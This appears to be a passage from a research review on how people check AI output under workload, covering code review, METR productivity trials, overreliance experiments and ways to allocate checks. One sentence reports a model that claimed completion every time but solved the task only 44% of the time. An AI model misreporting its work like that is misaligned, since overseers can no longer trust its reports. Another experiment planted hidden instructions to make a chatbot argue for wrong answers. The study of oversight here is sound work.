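More people were also contributing code, so the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The table shows what happened to every 100 changes in the earlier period and to the corresponding 310 in the later period. The counts are approximate because they combine several of the paper's rounded figures.

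| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 100 |

The number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times what it was before. On average, each commented on only about a tenth more changes but approved nearly twice as many without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently had time for only a limited number of detailed reviews, much as clinicians who got more reminders didn't accept more of them in total.

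Automated reviewers took over much of the rest. The share of changes that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. Length is only a rough guide to how long a check takes. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which discusses AI in scientific research, argues that checking time depends on how new the work is, what evidence is available, how much the checker knows and how serious an error would be.

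He and colleagues measured how long changes took to get through review, including waiting time, rather than how many minutes reviewers spent reading. AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also got about 9% more human comments and were no less likely to get a human review. Reviewers therefore don't seem to have reviewed AI code more lightly than other code. Review became lighter over time for the company's code as a whole.

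Waiting times across the company rose during 2025. They then fell because a smaller share of changes went through detailed human review, not because people reviewed faster. Among changes that got a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the increase in volume, 114 hours at the peak and still about 73 hours in 2026.

### Too much to review, or too little reason to?

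Workload is only one of several possible causes of the thinner reviews, and the data can't separate them. The company's target rewarded merged changes, and He and colleagues mention no matching target for careful review, so programmers may have put writing code and approving it quickly ahead of reading it. The automated reviewers arrived at about the same time, and a person might reasonably spend less time on code that a tool had already examined. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically, so some of the missing reviews reflect company policy rather than the choices of busy reviewers.

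In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), participants in hackathons, where teams build software in a short time, described the effect of time pressure. Some preferred to take AI code in small pieces that they could review, but under pressure they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. Others worked in areas they didn't fully understand and couldn't reliably judge whether the code was right, so more time alone might not have helped them.

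Adding reviewers reduces the load on each one, but the new reviewers may be less expert. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, warn that overloaded experts may resign and that the junior colleagues who replace them may trust AI output more and approve it faster. The reviewer counts from He and colleagues don't test this prediction.

### Would reverts reveal weak review?

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, known as reverts, fell slightly. It should have risen if lighter review had let many more bad changes through. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature for the same part of the codebase. He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out less visible problems.

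Programmers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and find the change easier to undo than to repair. A security hole can stay unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to understand may slow down future programmers even if it never fails.

At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers submitted an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many changes overall, so bug fixes made up a larger share of changes. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were repairing new AI-written code or finally fixing old faults.

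Rapid growth also makes the share of reverts look smaller. Suppose programmers revert 2% of changes, always a month later. If the number of changes grows by 9% a month, roughly the company's average rate, each month's reverts come from the previous month's smaller batch and equal only 1.8% of the current month's changes. This could hide a small rise in the failure rate, though not a large one.

Better code could also hide weaker review. If 10% of changes contain a serious fault and reviewers catch half of these, 5% of changes are merged with a serious fault. If better AI models cut the share with faults to 7% but reviewers catch only 30% of them, 4.9% are merged with one. The share of changes reverted would barely move, even though reviewers had become much worse at finding faults.

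Another possibility is that reviewers' comments had never prevented many reverts. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, and a company could lose this benefit without seeing more reverts.

Even if the failure rate stays constant, 3.1 times as many changes means 3.1 times as many failures, so customers experience more of them.

### What an approval shows

A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to criticize, or may have clicked without reading. Approvals are ambiguous in the same way when a coding agent asks its user for permission to run a command or change a file. If nearly all of its requests are harmless, a careful user and one who never reads them will both approve almost everything. Agreement rates for other AI advice have the same problem.

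A change in the approval rate as users gain experience would be just as hard to interpret. Experienced users might approve more requests because they have learned which ones are safe, because their clearer instructions lead the agent to propose fewer bad actions, or because they have stopped reading the requests. They may also let the agent run routine commands without asking. The remaining requests would then be riskier on average, so the approval rate could fall even though the user was checking fewer actions. Someone who lets an agent run freely but watches its work and interrupts it may supervise it more closely than someone who approves every step without checking it.

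Researchers could learn more by planting harmful requests and measuring how often users refuse them. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, asked 349 technical workers what permissions they gave agents and how they reviewed the results, but its published analysis is about productivity. The answers about permissions and review are also self-reports, which can't show whether people catch harmful requests.

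### When experienced developers took longer with AI

At the company in He and colleagues' study, developers produced more code, and their coworkers reviewed less of it in detail. An earlier trial at METR tested whether AI saved time when the finished code had to meet a high standard. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers completed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed.

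The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

The trial has a sound unaided baseline because the same people did comparable work with and without AI. According to *Study finds AI tools made open source software developers 19 percent slower*, screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent less time writing code, testing it and looking for information, but that this saved less time than they spent writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted less than 44% of the AI's code without changing it. The trial can't show how much of the delay came from checking, because the researchers randomized access to AI, not whether people checked its output.

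It also counted the developer's time, including any revisions after a colleague's review, but not the colleague's time. If AI makes a developer faster but the reviewer slower, a trial like this will overstate the time saved.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that are several generations old. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both include no effect.

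*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes these estimates as unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. The researchers think AI saved developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but regard their data as very weak evidence of how much.

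Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was busy. Developers in the first trial mostly had to check the AI's work on the task they were doing, but someone running several agents has to divide their attention among them, as the drone operators did.

In the newest comparison, a pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone had AI, so the pilot doesn't show how either group compares with unaided people. The task also suits AI unusually well, because people can measure a program's speed by running it. The time saved could be smaller on tasks where faults are hard to see.

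In METR's survey, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable as before. METR's own staff, who knew about the mistaken estimates in the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar gap in actual output. Developers using AI wrote much more code, but the amount of software they released rose by less. A shortage of reviewers could be one reason, but so could any other step required before a release.

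### Not knowing when to stop

The cognitive engineer Karen Feigh uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental effort people spend working out whether AI output is good enough. She links the term to a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article first published by The Conversation, she traces the problem to David Woods's 1985 observation that automation takes over part of the work but leaves the person responsible for the result.

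A software practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described having to go through AI output line by line, and felt they should do more because AI made more possible. AI can therefore add to workload by producing output that needs checking and by raising expectations.

Feigh points out that people who write something generally know when it is finished, or at least good enough. Someone checking it doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. If they find nothing, the work may be sound or they may not have looked hard enough. Automated tests help only if they cover the behavior that matters, and an agent's report that it has finished is weak evidence. In one set of trials described by Jarmak, a model submitted work every time but solved the task only 44% of the time.

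A reviewer could in principle calculate when to stop rereading a change. Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious fault, a ten-minute reading finds it half the time, and a fault that slips through wastes 600 minutes later. The first reading saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 600 = 15 minutes, which is more than the ten it takes. If it finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 2.6%. A second reading would then save only about 8 minutes, so the reviewer should stop after the first. But if 10% of changes contained a serious fault, a second reading would save almost 16 minutes, and the reviewer should stop after the second.

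Reviewers rarely know these numbers, and the share of faulty changes may shift with every new model. Nor can reviewers easily learn the numbers from experience, because someone who stops checking too early may never hear about the fault they missed.

People also have other reasons to stop checking early. Feigh notes that finding an error creates more work, since somebody has to correct it and check the correction. An hour of checking may show only that nothing was wrong, so it produces less visible progress than writing code. As AI improves, people find errors less often and become more likely to miss those that remain, just as airport screeners miss rare threats more often than common ones.

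Feigh cites research that found gains in office work, and she doesn't conclude that AI always takes people more time than it saves. The burden of reviewing depends partly on what other work is waiting. If spending ten minutes on one change also takes ten minutes from colleagues waiting for their own reviews, each reading in the example takes 20 minutes in total instead of ten. With 5% of changes faulty, even the first reading would no longer be worthwhile.

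## When assisted people do worse than people alone

On average, people with AI advice do better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, people alone or the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

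The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unaided people. But the combination scored 0.23 lower (0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

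People and AI together scored 0.27 below the better of the person or the AI working alone on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 above on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

### How a pair can beat the person and lose to the AI

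Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others, who gave people an AI that was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. They would have been right 73% of the time if they had accepted every AI verdict. So for every 100 reviews, they must have overruled the AI four more times when it was right than when it was wrong.

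People identifying birds in pictures were right 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the AI. The AI was wrong on 27 of every 100 pictures, and people corrected at least 17 of those errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

AI assistance is most likely to do harm when the AI is less accurate than the person, but the evidence on such cases is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, people who were better than the AI still gained 0.46 from working with it.

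The newer *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI, gives less reason for optimism. AI agents searched for and selected the papers, then extracted the figures. The analysis estimates from 1,955 results in 420 papers that AI improves people's performance by 0.53. Only 171 results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in these the combination scored 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI working alone. People gained a lot when the AI was stronger than they were, but not when it was weaker. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some extraction errors may remain.

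In health care, too, most studies report benefits from combining people and AI. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than what happened to patients.

These averages do not show whether busy people do worse with AI than without it, because Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) did not include workload, deadlines or task priority among the factors they compared. The typical experiment also did not closely resemble a job. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that people typically made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right.

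Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback. Human-AI combinations in those conditions tended to do better, especially when the AI also explained its advice. However, no experiment directly compared people with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain this.

### Losing on the AI's errors, winning overall

Riedl and Weidmann reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and others in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026). The 1,621 participants who had AI assistance saw its answer and an explanation but couldn't ask it anything. They did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. But on average they did better than both unaided people and the AI, because they gained so much on the questions it got right. If the experiment had included only questions the AI got wrong, its assistance would have seemed harmful overall.

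Riedl and Weidmann, by contrast, found that people did better with help from an AI model that was less accurate than they were. In their study, 667 people answered questions in math, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with an AI model. They got 55.5% right alone. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, got only 39% right, but chatting with it raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points. People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve.

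The two groups had different questions and different AI systems, so conversation may not be what protected people from the AI's errors. The puzzle solvers in Shaw and Nave's experiments could also chat with their AI, and its wrong answers still lowered their accuracy. But hidden instructions made that chatbot give a wrong answer and justify it, whereas a model that is merely stuck may still offer a useful fact or a first step.

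### Hard judgments

People seem to handle AI advice worst when they are unsure of the answer themselves. *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024) recorded the brain activity of 34 people as they identified objects in distorted pictures. For each picture, they had six seconds to answer alone, then saw it again with the AI's answer, which was right 80% of the time. The researchers used brain signals from the first look to sort each person's pictures into low and high mental workload.

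People with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on low-workload pictures, but less accurate than the AI alone on high-workload ones. Their odds of rejecting wrong advice were only about a tenth as high on high-workload pictures as on low-workload ones. They were no more likely to adopt right advice, so they hadn't simply decided to trust the AI whenever a picture was hard.

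Participants in this experiment had no second task, so the workload came from the picture. Someone who can't make out the object has nothing to compare the AI's answer with, however busy they are. The researchers report the loss relative to the AI, not to people's own first answers, so the result doesn't show that assisted people did worse than people alone.

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to work out professions from short biographies. They rated a biography as difficult if people working alone disagreed about it. People accepted more wrong advice on difficult biographies. When the AI was wrong, people with its advice were less accurate than people without it at every level of difficulty. When the AI highlighted the words behind its answer, people accepted less wrong advice on easy biographies but not on difficult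 ones.

These researchers deliberately picked AI errors that most people in a pilot study had not made themselves, so the wrong advice could mislead many people who would otherwise have been right. No participants judged the cases the AI got right without seeing its advice, so the experiment can't show whether the AI lowered accuracy overall. Harder tasks don't always make people rely more on AI. The same paper cites an experiment by Cao and Huang in which people looked at AI recommendations for longer on difficult tasks but didn't agree with them more often.

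In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested people on the questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. People alone got 28.4% right and the AI alone got 37.7%. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations, they got 38.3%.

Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, where the increase was not statistically significant. Weighted by how often the AI was right, these gains account for the whole improvement:

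0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3 ≈ 6.6 + 3.3 = 9.9 points

Xu and colleagues describe this pattern as overreliance. It is milder than the problem with the biographies, because people did no worse when the AI was wrong than they had without help. The second suggestion may have kept them from doing worse, since it could be right when the first was wrong, although people tended to focus on the first.

People also had little to add. Most people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the full set of questions. Choosing between the human and AI answers by their confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to just 69.3%. The participants were not experts, and experts might have caught more errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written medical cases in which medical professionals and AI systems together diagnosed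 more accurately than either alone, because the people and the AI made different errors.

### The cases side by side

The table compares twelve of the main cases. "Same for all" means that the researchers did not vary the factor.

| Case | What raised the load | How priority was set | Direct measure of checking | Unaided baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space capsule, Manzey and colleagues | Same for all (three tasks) | Same for all | Yes, readings opened | Yes | Much worse on one wrong diagnosis, slightly better overall |
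| Drone control, Alami and colleagues | Three levels of workload | High or low for the AI-assisted task | Partly, false alerts identified | No | Busier operators relied more and verified less |
| Gauges, Parasuraman and colleagues | Two extra tasks | Instructions favored the other tasks | No, failures caught | Yes | People missed many of the software's failures |
| Steering targets, Sato and colleagues | Harder steering | Demanding or lenient target | Yes, eye tracking | No | Fewer looks at the gauges, more errors on real alerts |
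| Drone alarms, Wickens and colleagues | Failures while inspecting a target | Same for all | Yes, looks at the gauges | Yes | Busy pilots did worse with poor alarms than with none |
| Puzzles, Shaw and Nave | 30 seconds per puzzle | Same for all | No | Yes | Wrong advice followed about as often, AI still helped |
| Alien medicines, Swaroop and colleagues | Timer | Same for all | No | Yes | More flawed advice accepted when shown first, AI still helped |
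| Tumor cells, Rosbach and colleagues | Ten seconds per image | Same for all | No | Yes | As many harmful switches, AI still reduced the average error |
| Company reports, Beck and colleagues | Having to type corrections | Small bonus | No | No | Fewer corrections with typing, no clear effect of the bonus |
| Prescribing, Lyell and colleagues | Longer lists, interruptions | Same for all | Yes, handbook pages opened | Yes | Wrong alerts much worse than none, no clear effect of load on errors |
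| Code review, He and colleagues | 3.1 times as many changes | Company target for output | Partly, review comments | No | A smaller share of changes got a detailed review |
| Programming, Becker and colleagues | Same for all | Same for all | Partly, screen recordings | Yes | Tasks took 19% longer with AI |

Assisted people did worse overall than people working alone in three of these cases: the busy pilots with poor alarms, the medical students whose software was wrong for half of their patients, and the programmers. A heavier workload made a useful aid harmful only for the pilots. Even a poor alarm made them faster in quiet periods, but in busy periods they caught far fewer failures with a poor alarm than with none.

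The chatbot helped about as much with a time limit as without one. For people who saw the advice together with the alien puzzle, the benefit grew from 11 points without a time limit to 23 with one.

The difference may come from how load affects unaided work. Pilots without an alarm still caught nearly all failures when they were busy, so an alarm could help little and its errors could do a lot of harm. The deadlines made unaided people much worse at the puzzles, which left more room for the AI to help. This fits the model, in which load makes the AI harmful only if people would have coped well without it. But the groups of pilots were small, and the poor alarms were very unreliable.

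The studies in the table also don't show whether giving a task low priority can make assisted people do worse than people working alone. Alami et al. and Sato et al. both varied how much one task mattered compared with others, but neither had people work without the AI or the alerts. Some of the experiments on pay did include people working alone, but their participants had only one task, so they had no other task to prioritize over it.

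We also can't rank the causes by comparing rows. The chatbot was wrong half the time, and the capsule aid was wrong on about one in seven faults. The pathologists were experts, unlike the puzzle solvers. Any of these differences could explain a larger effect in one row.

### Several tasks or one deadline

*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* groups time pressure and cognitive load as conditions that can make people worse at detecting errors and more likely to accept AI output. The cases in the table seem inconsistent on this point. Drone operators verified fewer alerts when they had more to do, but puzzle solvers followed wrong advice about as often with a 30-second limit as without one.

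Much of the conflict between these findings arises because the researchers measured different things. Alami and colleagues counted verified alerts, which is roughly a measure of how often people checked. Shaw and Nave recorded whether people's final answers matched the chatbot's. People can check less without following more wrong advice, as Sato and colleagues' students did when steering was hard and as the medical students did when drug lists were long.

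The deadline did harm the puzzle solvers in another way. Among people who opened the chatbot once or never, accuracy fell from 51.5% without the time limit to 34.0% with it. These people had little advice to follow, so most of this drop must have come from their own reasoning. People who used the chatbot and doubted its answer would have had the same trouble finding a better one in time.

Having several tasks also gives people a reason to skip checks that a deadline on one task doesn't. A drone operator who skips a check can spend those seconds on another task that earns points, while a puzzle solver just finishes early. The operator also has to look away from something else to get the evidence, whereas the puzzle solver has it all in view.

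In the puzzle experiment, people who used the chatbot already followed about three quarters of its wrong answers without a time limit, so adding one had limited room to increase that share. In the alien experiment, people who saw the advice first accepted fewer than half of the flawed recommendations without a timer, and clearly more with one. Deadlines can therefore increase overreliance, as multitasking can.

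A cleaner test would give everyone the same task and the same AI, add a deadline for some people and a second task for others, and record both whether people checked the AI's advice and their final answers. None of the cases in the table used this design.

### Three routes below the baseline

**Accepting wrong advice** is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Medical students, for example, withheld most of the safe drugs that the software wrongly warned against. The experiments with the biographies and with one-way advice found the same kind of harm. But accepting wrong advice lowers overall performance only if the AI is wrong often enough. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time and still raised overall accuracy.

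Assisted people can miss a problem because no alert came. Medical students prescribed many more dangerous drugs when the software failed to warn them than when it was switched off. People who supervised the gauge software missed its failures mostly when they also had to steer and manage fuel. So the evidence that workload matters is stronger for missed problems than for accepted advice. Even so, people with good gauge software could outperform people without it.

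Assisted people can lose time to checking. The programmers were slower with AI partly because they had to review its output. Onnasch and colleagues' students watched the gauges as much with their worst alarm as without one, so it freed no attention for their other tasks. The busy pilots whose alarms were mostly false lost time by putting off their checks, often until it was too late.

An aid can also add to the mental load it is meant to reduce. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, people doing several tasks in a simulation had a non-AI tool that listed recent changes on their screen. They rated their mental load at 7.17, compared with 6.29 for people without the tool. The researchers suspect that people were too busy with other tasks to make full use of the list.

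Checking more carefully reduces the harm from wrong advice and missing alerts, but takes more time. Experiments that measure only accuracy don't show the extra time.

People can also do worse with AI when there is no advice to check. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. Twelve teams believed their third member was an AI, but it was a human expert. These teams passed through fewer rings than ten all-human teams, and the gap was clear only at the harder levels. People with the supposed AI talked less and made more steering movements, which suggests poor coordination. The two kinds of team had different members and took part in separate phases of the experiment, so other differences between them may have contributed to the gap.

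## Dividing work, setting priorities and protecting time for checks

Whoever designs a team decides how many people check the AI's output, which items they check, what else they have to do and how the software presents its advice. Few experiments have tested these choices on people who were short of time, so much of the evidence comes from models or from experiments with a single task.

### How many people does checking take?

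Suppose an AI system produces 60 items an hour and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all would take three people working full time. One person can check at most 20 an hour, which leaves two thirds unchecked. If that person also spends half of each hour on other work, they can check at most ten, and five in six go unchecked.

Software can check some things, such as whether the figures in an invoice add up. In an example from *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), software checks 20% of the items and people have time to check half of the rest, so the share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%.

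Three people would be too few for the 60 items in practice, because items don't arrive evenly and some checks take longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to this problem. If checks take three minutes on average, with a standard deviation of three minutes, and items arrive at random, the average wait before a check starts is:

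wait = 3 minutes × load / (1 − load)

The load is the share of a checker's time that incoming items take up. At 15 items an hour, the load is 75% and items wait 9 minutes on average. The average wait rises to 27 minutes at 18 items an hour and 57 minutes at 19. At 20, the queue grows without limit. The 60 items therefore require four people, because three would each get 20 an hour.

Workload estimates should also include the time spent correcting errors, even those found much later. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the check misses and that later takes about 2 hours 20 minutes to fix. The AI reduces the average time per task from 60 minutes to 51. Yet if a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a longer wait with the AI (42 minutes) than without it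 (33 minutes), because an occasional long repair delays all the tasks queued behind it. The AI shortens the wait only if the team would be busy more than 76% of the time without it.

Their model also predicts that reviewers with a long queue will check only the riskier drafts and spend less time on each. In one calculation, risky drafts became more common, which made the queue longer. A check was then worthwhile only if a draft had at least a 33% chance of error, up from 11%. The model includes no data on people, but Alami and colleagues' drone operators also verified less when they were busy. A team with just enough people for an average day may therefore check least carefully when risky drafts are most common.

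Even a more accurate AI can let more errors through if the workload grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI makes them easier to produce. Even if better screening halves its error rate, the agency approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

### Which items to check

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared ways of choosing which answers to review when there isn't time to review them all. They used 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, with an error planted in half of them. When only 144 answers (20%) could be reviewed, choosing at random left 80% of the wrong answers unreviewed, while choosing the answers with the highest estimated risk of error left 60.5%. No method could have left less than 60%, because there were 360 wrong answers and only 144 reviews.

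Park and colleagues argue that risk alone is the wrong criterion, and rank answers by:

review value = risk of error × ease of correction × impact / time to check

This ranking left about as many wrong answers unreviewed as the ranking by risk, but it selected 102 errors that a reviewer could correct from the available evidence, compared with 43 for the ranking by risk. However, more of the serious errors remained. In the run broken down by type of error, this ranking selected none of the answers that overstated how widely a finding applied.

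The simulation had no human reviewers and gave no credit for stopping a wrong answer that nobody could correct. At work, a reviewer can often withhold such an answer, which may prevent most of the damage. Leaving out ease of correction and ranking items by risk × damage / time would then make more sense. If two payments take equally long to check, one with a 2% chance of error and £5,000 at stake would come before one with a 20% chance of error and £100 at stake, since the expected losses are £100 and £20.

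The AI's own confidence is a convenient estimate of risk. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), human reviewers checked a language model's decisions about data from clinical trial plans. They agreed with the model on 35 of the 40 items it was least confident about, and on all 24 items chosen at random from the rest. Errors seemed more common when the model's confidence was low, but the samples were small. Even if the model had been wrong on 12% of the other items, a random sample of 24 would have contained no errors about one time in 20.

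A team that checks only low-confidence items will never find the errors that the AI makes confidently, so some checks should be random. Random checks also show how accurate the AI is overall. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested how well 200 human checks, spread across levels of AI confidence, could estimate an OpenAI model's accuracy on a multiple-choice exam. The estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when each level got checks in proportion to its number of answers, and by 4.6 points when every level got the same number of checks. A simple random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, so a team that picks items at random gets an estimate almost as accurate as the proportional one.

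### Giving checks their own time

People in the flight-task experiments caught failures best when they had nothing else to do, so it makes sense to give checkers time with no other task instead of expecting them to check between phone calls. Two people who both answer calls and check could take turns, one answering calls while the other checks. The pair has no more time in total, but the person checking no longer has a reason to cut a check short.

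When people have to check AI advice while doing another task, a manager can tell them which comes first. Vague instructions about priorities have often had little effect, but Sato and colleagues changed how students divided their attention by giving them a numerical steering target. An office might similarly require staff to open the source document for every flagged item, even if callers have to wait up to five minutes. Staff would then know what they may neglect as well as what they must do. However, Sato and colleagues set their target for the competing task, so their results don't show that a target for checking would work equally well. Paying people for accuracy could support such a rule, but it probably helps only where they have evidence they can use.

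People need more than time to check AI advice. Jarmak points out that a workflow can include a person who sees too little, is brought in too late, has no practical way to check the work or lacks the authority to stop it.

### Two checkers can be no better than one

If two people check every item independently and each catches 70% of the errors, together they miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But people often put in less effort when somebody else shares the job, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) examined this in two experiments where people cross-checked an automated system, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. In experiments of this type, people who thought a partner was watching the same system checked it less than people who worked alone. In one of them, two partners together did not make significantly more checks than one person alone.

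If sharing the job lowers each person's catch rate from 70% to 45%, the two together miss about 30% of the errors (0.55 × 0.55). That is no better than one person working alone, and it takes up to twice as much time. The pair would do even worse if both tended to overlook the same errors.

The other checker can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects such as cracks and soldering faults, according to The Psychologist. Gizmodo reports that participants found fewer defects if they believed a competent robot had already inspected the boards. Social loafing could also be one reason for the lighter reviews at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

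Social loafing was weaker when people expected feedback on their individual performance. A manager could therefore make one named person responsible for each item and have a colleague recheck a random tenth without seeing the first person's decision. At 60 items an hour and three minutes per check, this adds 18 minutes of checking for each hour's items, compared with 180 for a full second check.

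### Automation that steps in when people are busy

A designer can also have software take over some work when people get too busy. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this with 24 US Army aviators, who did four tasks at once in a version of the flight-task battery. Software estimated each aviator's workload from moment to moment and, when it rose too high, either suggested handing over a task or took the task over without asking. The software scored about 80% of the maximum on most tasks, slightly better than a novice.

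The aviators did better when they chose whether to hand over a task. They scored an average of 69 out of 100 on the radio task when the software made suggestions and 44 when it took over by itself. They also scored higher on questions about what was happening in the simulation (84% against 64%). They spent less time looking at a task when they had chosen to hand it over. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-placed trust, but the software made enough mistakes that the aviators may instead have been checking too little.

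In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the levels at which the software would step in. Vogl and colleagues conclude that this more transparent display raised workload, and they recommend leaving it out during demanding phases of flight. Their published averages don't clearly support this. The aviators rated their workload almost the same with the panel (61.0 out of 100) as without it (61.4). The conclusion comes from a composite of ten measures. The panel had its clearest effects on multitasking efficiency and monitoring, and both seem to have been better with it. The panel also showed only when the software would take over a task, not whether it was doing the task correctly, so the result is weak evidence against giving people more information for their checks.

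All sessions used this kind of automation, so the experiment can't show whether it works better than a fixed division of tasks. One risk is that the automation fails at the busiest moment. If three tasks each need 40% of a person's attention, automating one reduces the load from 120% to 80%. If the automation then fails, the load returns to 120%, and the person may not know what state the task is in. In the capsule experiment, which compared three versions of an aid, students who had used the most automated version had trouble when they went back to working by hand. During busy periods, it may be safer to let low-priority work wait than to automate a task in which errors could do serious harm.

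### Answering first, or asking for advice

Software can also withhold its advice until people have thought about the problem. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this in three experiments where people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. None of the alternatives to showing the advice immediately made people significantly more accurate overall.

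In the first experiment, 80 people could ask for the AI's verdict, and did so for 27% of the face pairs. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's errors but also missed correct advice. Overall, they did about as well as when they always saw the verdict. In the second experiment, people always saw the verdict but could ask for a rating of how similar the faces were. They seem to have asked mainly when they doubted the verdict, and they then followed it less often, even when it was right.

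In the third experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. When it did, they changed their answer 44% of the time. The table shows errors per 1,000 decisions.

| Type of error | Advice shown immediately | Advice shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 21 | 9 |
| Made the AI's error before seeing any advice | – | 19 |
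| Total | 77 | 68 |

People who answered first accepted less than half as much wrong advice as people who saw the advice immediately. But in another 19 cases they made the same mistake as the AI on their own, so there was no disagreement to alert them. In total, they ended up with the AI's wrong answer 28 times, compared with 21 times for the people who saw the advice immediately. A system that alerts people only when their answer differs from the AI's can't help with errors they both make.

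Answering first also takes time. If an item takes ten minutes to do from scratch and three minutes to check, a person who answers first every time loses the seven minutes the AI would have saved on each item. Answering first therefore suits a few high-stakes decisions better than a long queue. Even then, it offers limited protection under time pressure, as in the alien experiment.

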